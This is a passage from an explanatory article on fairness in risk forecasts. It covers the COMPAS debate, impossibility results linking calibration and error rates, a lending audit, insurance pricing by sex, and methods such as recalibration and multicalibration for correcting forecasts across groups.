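| Had a new arrest, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw racial bias in the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its case on figures like those in the last row, where a flag means roughly the same thing for both races. ProPublica replied that the tool looks very different to defendants whom it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

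Both sides had their figures right. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants it flagged. For white defendants, the same shares are 23% and 41%. Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool was therefore more likely to flag those who were Black, but among defendants it flagged, it was slightly less likely to be wrong about those who were Black.

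*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The two-year rearrest rate for all defendants should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake also affects precision but hardly changes the false positive rates.

### Why the false positive rates differ

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a formula links the two sides' figures. The formula uses precision (the share of flagged people who have the outcome) and sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags).

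Suppose a proportion p of a group has the outcome. The tool correctly flags p × sensitivity of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the proportion of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. For example, this would be true of two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates if precision and sensitivity were 60% in both.

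| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 240 | 120 |
| All flags (correct flags / 0.6) | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of people who have the outcome in each. But people without the outcome are almost three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

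The formula also shows that base rates account for about 16 of the 21 percentage points in the COMPAS gap. If both races had the precision (61%) and sensitivity (63%) that COMPAS achieved for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still be about 42% and 26%.

Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the rate for white defendants while precision stayed equal, COMPAS would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%.

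### Three conditions that conflict

COMPAS flags are yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. Forecasts are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average forecast in both groups.
3. People who don't have the outcome get the same average forecast in both groups.

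Forecasts can be required to meet three conditions. They should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% chance have the outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average forecast in every group, and so should people who don't. "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that forecasts can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the forecasts are perfect, giving 100% to everyone who has the outcome and 0% to everyone else.

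The proof is short. Call the average forecast y for people with the outcome and x for people without it. If forecasts are calibrated within a group, they add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). In the job-loss example, x is 0.136 × (1 − y) for group A and 0.087 × (1 − y) for group B. If the average forecast for workers who lose their jobs were 50% in both groups, the average for those who keep them would be 6.8% in A and 4.3% in B. When y is the same in both groups, x can be the same only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

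Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that forecasts can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on how anyone makes the forecasts, so it applies to judges and doctors as much as to language models.

### How large the violations must be

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness remains when forecasts can't meet all three conditions. Their formula uses the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0:

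miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between members of A and B who have the same forecast. Imbalance is the difference in forecasts between members of A and B who have the same outcome. Each is a weighted sum of these differences, with more weight on forecasts or outcomes that are common and include many people from both groups. The formula holds if forecasts are calibrated for the population as a whole.

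In the job-loss example, group A accounts for 60% of the workers who lose their jobs and 48.9% of those who keep them, a difference of 0.111. Forecasts of 12% and 8% match the true rates but still have a mean squared error of 0.0896, because we can't predict from the rates which workers will lose their jobs. Multiplying the error by the difference gives a total of 0.00996, all of it imbalance. Forecasting 10% for everyone replaces this unfairness with another kind, miscalibration. It also raises the error to 0.0900 and the total to 0.01000.

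Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Models that used more facts about each defendant were more accurate and had a smaller total of fairness violations. Standard methods for making a model fairer tended to reduce one violation, increase another and raise the total.

The total can hide problems, because a violation against one group can cancel a violation against the other. It also doesn't show which kind of unfairness is worse. The conflict is strict only for outcomes that either happen or don't. For outcomes with many values, such as income, Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example in which imperfect forecasts met all the conditions even though the groups' averages differed.

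### Exaggeration makes every violation worse

Every realistic forecast breaks at least one condition, but a stereotyped forecast is not just another way of choosing between them. The job-loss example shows why. In that example, the groups are the same size, and the model knows only each worker's group.

| Forecasts for A and B | Calibrated within groups? | Gap among workers who lose their jobs | Gap among workers who keep them | Mean squared error |
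|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 8% | Yes | 4 points | 4 points | 0.0896 |
| 10% and 10% | No | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 18% and 6% | No | 12 points | 12 points | 0.0916 |

Accurate forecasts fail the two balance conditions, and equal forecasts fail calibration. The exaggerated forecasts fail all three, and their imbalance is three times that of the accurate ones. (The accounting identity doesn't apply to them, since they aren't calibrated even for the population as a whole.)

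The extra squared error is the average of (forecast − true rate)². For equal forecasts it is (0.02² + 0.02²)/2, or 0.0004. For the exaggerated ones it is (0.06² + 0.02²)/2, or 0.0020, five times as much. Milder exaggeration, with forecasts of 14% and 6%, adds 0.0004, the same as ignoring the groups.

Even 0.0020 is only about 2% of the total error, so it could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy score. But its effect on decisions can be far larger. With a lender's limit of 15%, the exaggerated forecasts give false positive rates of 100% in group A and 0% in group B, while with accurate forecasts nobody is flagged.

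### The case for calibration

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that forecasts should be calibrated within groups and that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and a judge detained everyone with that score. Of those detained, 40% of the Black defendants would be held needlessly, compared with 20% of the white defendants. The judge would unknowingly be holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

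Long's main argument against equal false positive rates is an example about grading. Two sections of a course each hand in 30 papers. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the grader's Bs are correct. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, two of them mistaken, and section 2 gets 20, four of them mistaken. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that the student can't complain of bias against section 2, because the grader used the same rubric throughout.

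However, as Long accepts, calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose half the workers in A have a 4% risk of losing their jobs and the other half have a 20% risk, and anyone could tell which half a worker is in by reading their employer's accounts. A model that uses the accounts only for members of B, and forecasts 12% for every member of A, is still calibrated within both groups. Its forecasts for people in A are based on their group alone, which is what people usually object to in a stereotype. An auditor who requires calibration should also check that the model uses individual facts equally well for both groups.

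Calibrated forecasts don't guarantee that decisions will be equally reliable across groups. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose risk of default is at least 50%. In one group, half of the refused applicants have a 60% risk and half have an 80% risk. In the other group, all the refused applicants have a 60% risk. Every forecast is accurate, but 70% of the people refused in the first group would have defaulted, compared with 60% in the second. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for making decisions equally reliable across groups. The method requires knowing each person's group, and may require deciding some borderline cases at random.

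### The case for equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates is about the people a tool misclassifies. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that among people without the outcome, one group gets higher scores on average, though its members have done nothing to warrant them. Chouldechova showed how this can lead to unequal punishment. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have been arrested again serve an average of 12 months multiplied by their group's false positive rate in extra time. With the COMPAS figures, that is 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants.

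Differences in criminal records don't fully explain this gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

The main objection to requiring equal error rates is that people with the same risk would be treated differently. Long notes that, with calibrated scores, the only way to equalise false positive rates is to set a different threshold for each group. At some scores, a judge would then detain a white defendant and release a Black defendant who was just as likely to be arrested again. Requiring equal rates can also hurt the group it was meant to protect. If a high score earned a defendant a cash payment instead of detention, equal false positive rates would require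 a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would be paid.

Different thresholds can be justified on other grounds. Long accepts that if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, a higher threshold for detaining them may be right. But that argument depends on the harm caused by mistakes and would hold even if the base rates were equal.

Supporters of equal error rates can also question the base rates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that if arrest records exaggerate racial differences, a fairness rule that appears to reduce accuracy may bring forecasts closer to actual offending. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy scores based on arrests, but false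 positive rates calculated from the same records are also unreliable, so equalising them may overcorrect or undercorrect the bias.

### The case for ignoring the group

A third view is that forecasts should not use group membership at all. US law imposes this rule on lenders. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the fair lending laws were written, about 50 years ago, the main worry was the discretion of individual loan officers. Forbidding them to consider race or sex was a natural remedy. The rule is simple, and applying it doesn't require agreement on the correct base rates.

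A forecast that ignores race and sex can still be too high or too low for a particular race or sex. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. The lender's software did not use race or sex to set prices. If it had priced risk correctly, loans to every group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

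To find out why, the researchers built their own risk model from the same information, because the lender would not share its scores. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The lender's interest rates were consistent with the same errors, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

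Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors but hardly improved its ranking of borrowers. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier 66.7% of the time instead of 66.5%. The corrected model, which a lender could not legally use, would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. It would raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 points.

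The audit covers only one lender, which had to estimate each borrower's race and sex from names and other details. The researchers can't say what caused the errors, but they suggest that groups may differ in something the lender can't see, such as whether family or friends could help in a crisis.

The same ban makes women pay more for credit than their risk warrants. This is a problem even for a defender of the ban who could accept the errors described above, or even welcome cheaper credit for Black borrowers. COMPAS similarly overstated women's risk relative to men's. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

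### Can an accurate rate wrong an individual?

Another objection is that it can be wrong to judge a person by their group even when the group's rate is correct. A worker in group A with a very secure job might resent paying more for insurance because other members of A lose their jobs.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case of this kind in 2011, after the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged an exemption in EU law. The law required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states allow different prices where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. The court struck down the exemption with effect from December 2012, because the law aimed at equal prices and an exemption with no end date worked against that aim. It did not find that the statistics were wrong. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised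 the court, had argued more broadly that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as people's work and habits.

One reply is that every forecast relies on some group. A forecast based on a person's three previous arrests uses the rate for people with three previous arrests, and some of those people will never be arrested again. Anyone who objects to using sex or race but not arrest records needs to explain the difference. The usual explanation is that people don't choose their sex or race, and that institutions have long used both to exclude people. Forecasts based on social groups can also help maintain the differences they describe, as when a counsellor steers poor students away from university.

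Charging both groups the same price also makes the lower-risk group subsidise the higher-risk one. Suppose an insurer pays €1,000 to anyone who loses their job. The expected cost is €120 for a member of A and €80 for a member of B. If everyone pays €100, each member of B pays €20 towards the cost of insuring A. A society may decide that this is fair, just as healthy people help pay for the sick in many countries. But that is a decision about who should pay, and 10% is still the wrong forecast for both groups.

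The objection therefore applies to particular uses of a forecast. An insurer might be forbidden to set prices by sex while a clinic uses the same difference in risk between men and women to decide whom to screen. The objection also doesn't justify exaggerating a group's risk. If it is unfair to charge a member of A for a 12% risk, it is more unfair to charge them for an 18% risk.

### Correcting forecasts with real outcomes

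An organisation can improve the calibration of a language model's forecasts without retraining the model. To recalibrate them, it collects the model's forecasts for people whose outcomes it knows, sorts the forecasts by group and size, and calculates how often the outcome occurred in each set. It then replaces future forecasts in each set with the observed rate. If the model's forecast of job loss was 18% for 1,000 members of A and 120 of them lost their jobs, future forecasts of 18% for members of A become 12%. Finally, the organisation tests the correction on people whose data wasn't used to calculate it.

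A single adjustment in log-odds can correct a model's forecasts for a group when the error in log-odds is the same for every member. If the model starts from 18% for members of group A and the correct figure is 12%, the adjustment subtracts 0.48. Suppose one member's employer is losing money, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3. The model then forecasts 39.7%, and subtracting 0.48 in log-odds gives the correct 29.0%. If the model also uses the wrong likelihood ratio for the employer's losses, the single adjustment won't fix that error.

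Recalibration needs a lot of data. If the true rate is 12%, a sample of 1,000 people estimates it with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the difference between A's rate and the overall rate. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 4,000 people for each combination of group and forecast range. The outcomes may also not be known for a year or more, and a recession can change the rates in the meantime.

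A language model's forecasts can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the questions and the version of the model, so a correction based on one set-up may not work for another. Recalibration also can't recover facts that the model didn't use. If the model gives safe and risky workers in the same group the same forecast, they will still share a forecast after recalibration. Where the law forbids using a person's group, as in US lending, it may also forbid a separate correction for each group.

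### Overlapping groups

Forecasts can be calibrated for men, for women and for each ethnic group, yet wrong for every combination of the two. Suppose that, in another population, the four combinations are equally common and have these risks:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Group B | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Both groups | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model that forecasts 10% for everyone passes separate calibration checks on group A, group B, men and women. But its forecast is 2 percentage points too low for men in A and women in B, and 2 points too high for women in A and men in B.

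Multicalibration is meant to prevent this by requiring calibration in a large collection of groups, including overlapping ones. A common way to achieve it works as follows:

1. List the groups to protect, including combinations such as women in A, and choose how large an error to tolerate.
2. For each group and each range of forecasts, compare the average forecast with the share of people who had the outcome.
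3. Where the difference is too large, shift the forecasts of everyone in that group and range by the difference.
4. Check all the groups again, because correcting one group also changes the forecasts for groups that overlap with it.
5. Stop when no difference exceeds the limit, then test the result on new data.

The procedure can't return to an earlier set of forecasts, because every correction lowers the mean squared error on the data it uses. The reduction equals the share of people affected multiplied by the square of the shift. In the example, each of the four corrections shifts the forecasts for a quarter of the population by 2 percentage points, so each lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.02², or 0.0001.

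The amount of data needed grows quickly as groups are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which would need 160,000 people at 4,000 each, even without dividing them by size of forecast. A weaker standard called multiaccuracy requires only that the average error in each group be zero, which takes less data but can leave high forecasts too high and low ones too low. With too little data, the procedure starts adjusting forecasts to fit chance variation in the data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves limits on the error a procedure will make on new cases, and its applications include correcting reoffending forecasts across overlapping race and sex groups. The guarantee is weaker for procedures whose results change a lot when a single record is added or removed.

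### Finding errors among similar people

Multicalibration protects only the groups that somebody lists or that the procedure can search for. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use part of the data to learn which facts predict the outcome, and sort people who are alike in those facts into "pockets". They then use separate data to calculate the model's average error in each pocket and check whether the error differs between, say, Black and white people in the same pocket.

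The second step separates two problems that a simple comparison of groups mixes together. A model may underestimate risk for everyone in a pocket that happens to contain many Black people, in which case the error lies in how it uses the facts that define the pocket. It may also underestimate risk for Black people relative to similar white people, and the cause may then be the group label or something closely tied to it.

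Modenesi and colleagues planted errors affecting one group in 17 simulated datasets, and their method located the errors better than the best alternative in 15 of them. The method needs only the facts about each person, the forecasts and the outcomes, so an outsider could use it on a commercial language model without seeing how the model works. They have tested it on medical risk scores and image classifiers, but not on language models' forecasts.

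The method tests a pocket only if every group it compares has at least 100 people and at least 10 expected cases. At a rate of 8%, a group needs 125 people to have 10 expected cases, and its margin of error would still be almost 5 percentage points. A group can therefore meet the minimum and still be too small to detect an exaggeration from 12% to 14%. Errors in opposite directions within a pocket can also cancel out.

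An example from Modenesi and colleagues shows why the choice of outcome matters as much as the method. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and its scores were roughly calibrated for the cost of treatment in both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients, so the scores understated how much care they needed. Modenesi and colleagues converted the scores into forecasts of illness, using an artificial dataset based on the original records. They detected no error overall, but the forecasts were too low in a subset containing a third of the records. Black patients were overrepresented in that subset, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. An audit that compared the scores only with costs would have missed both problems.
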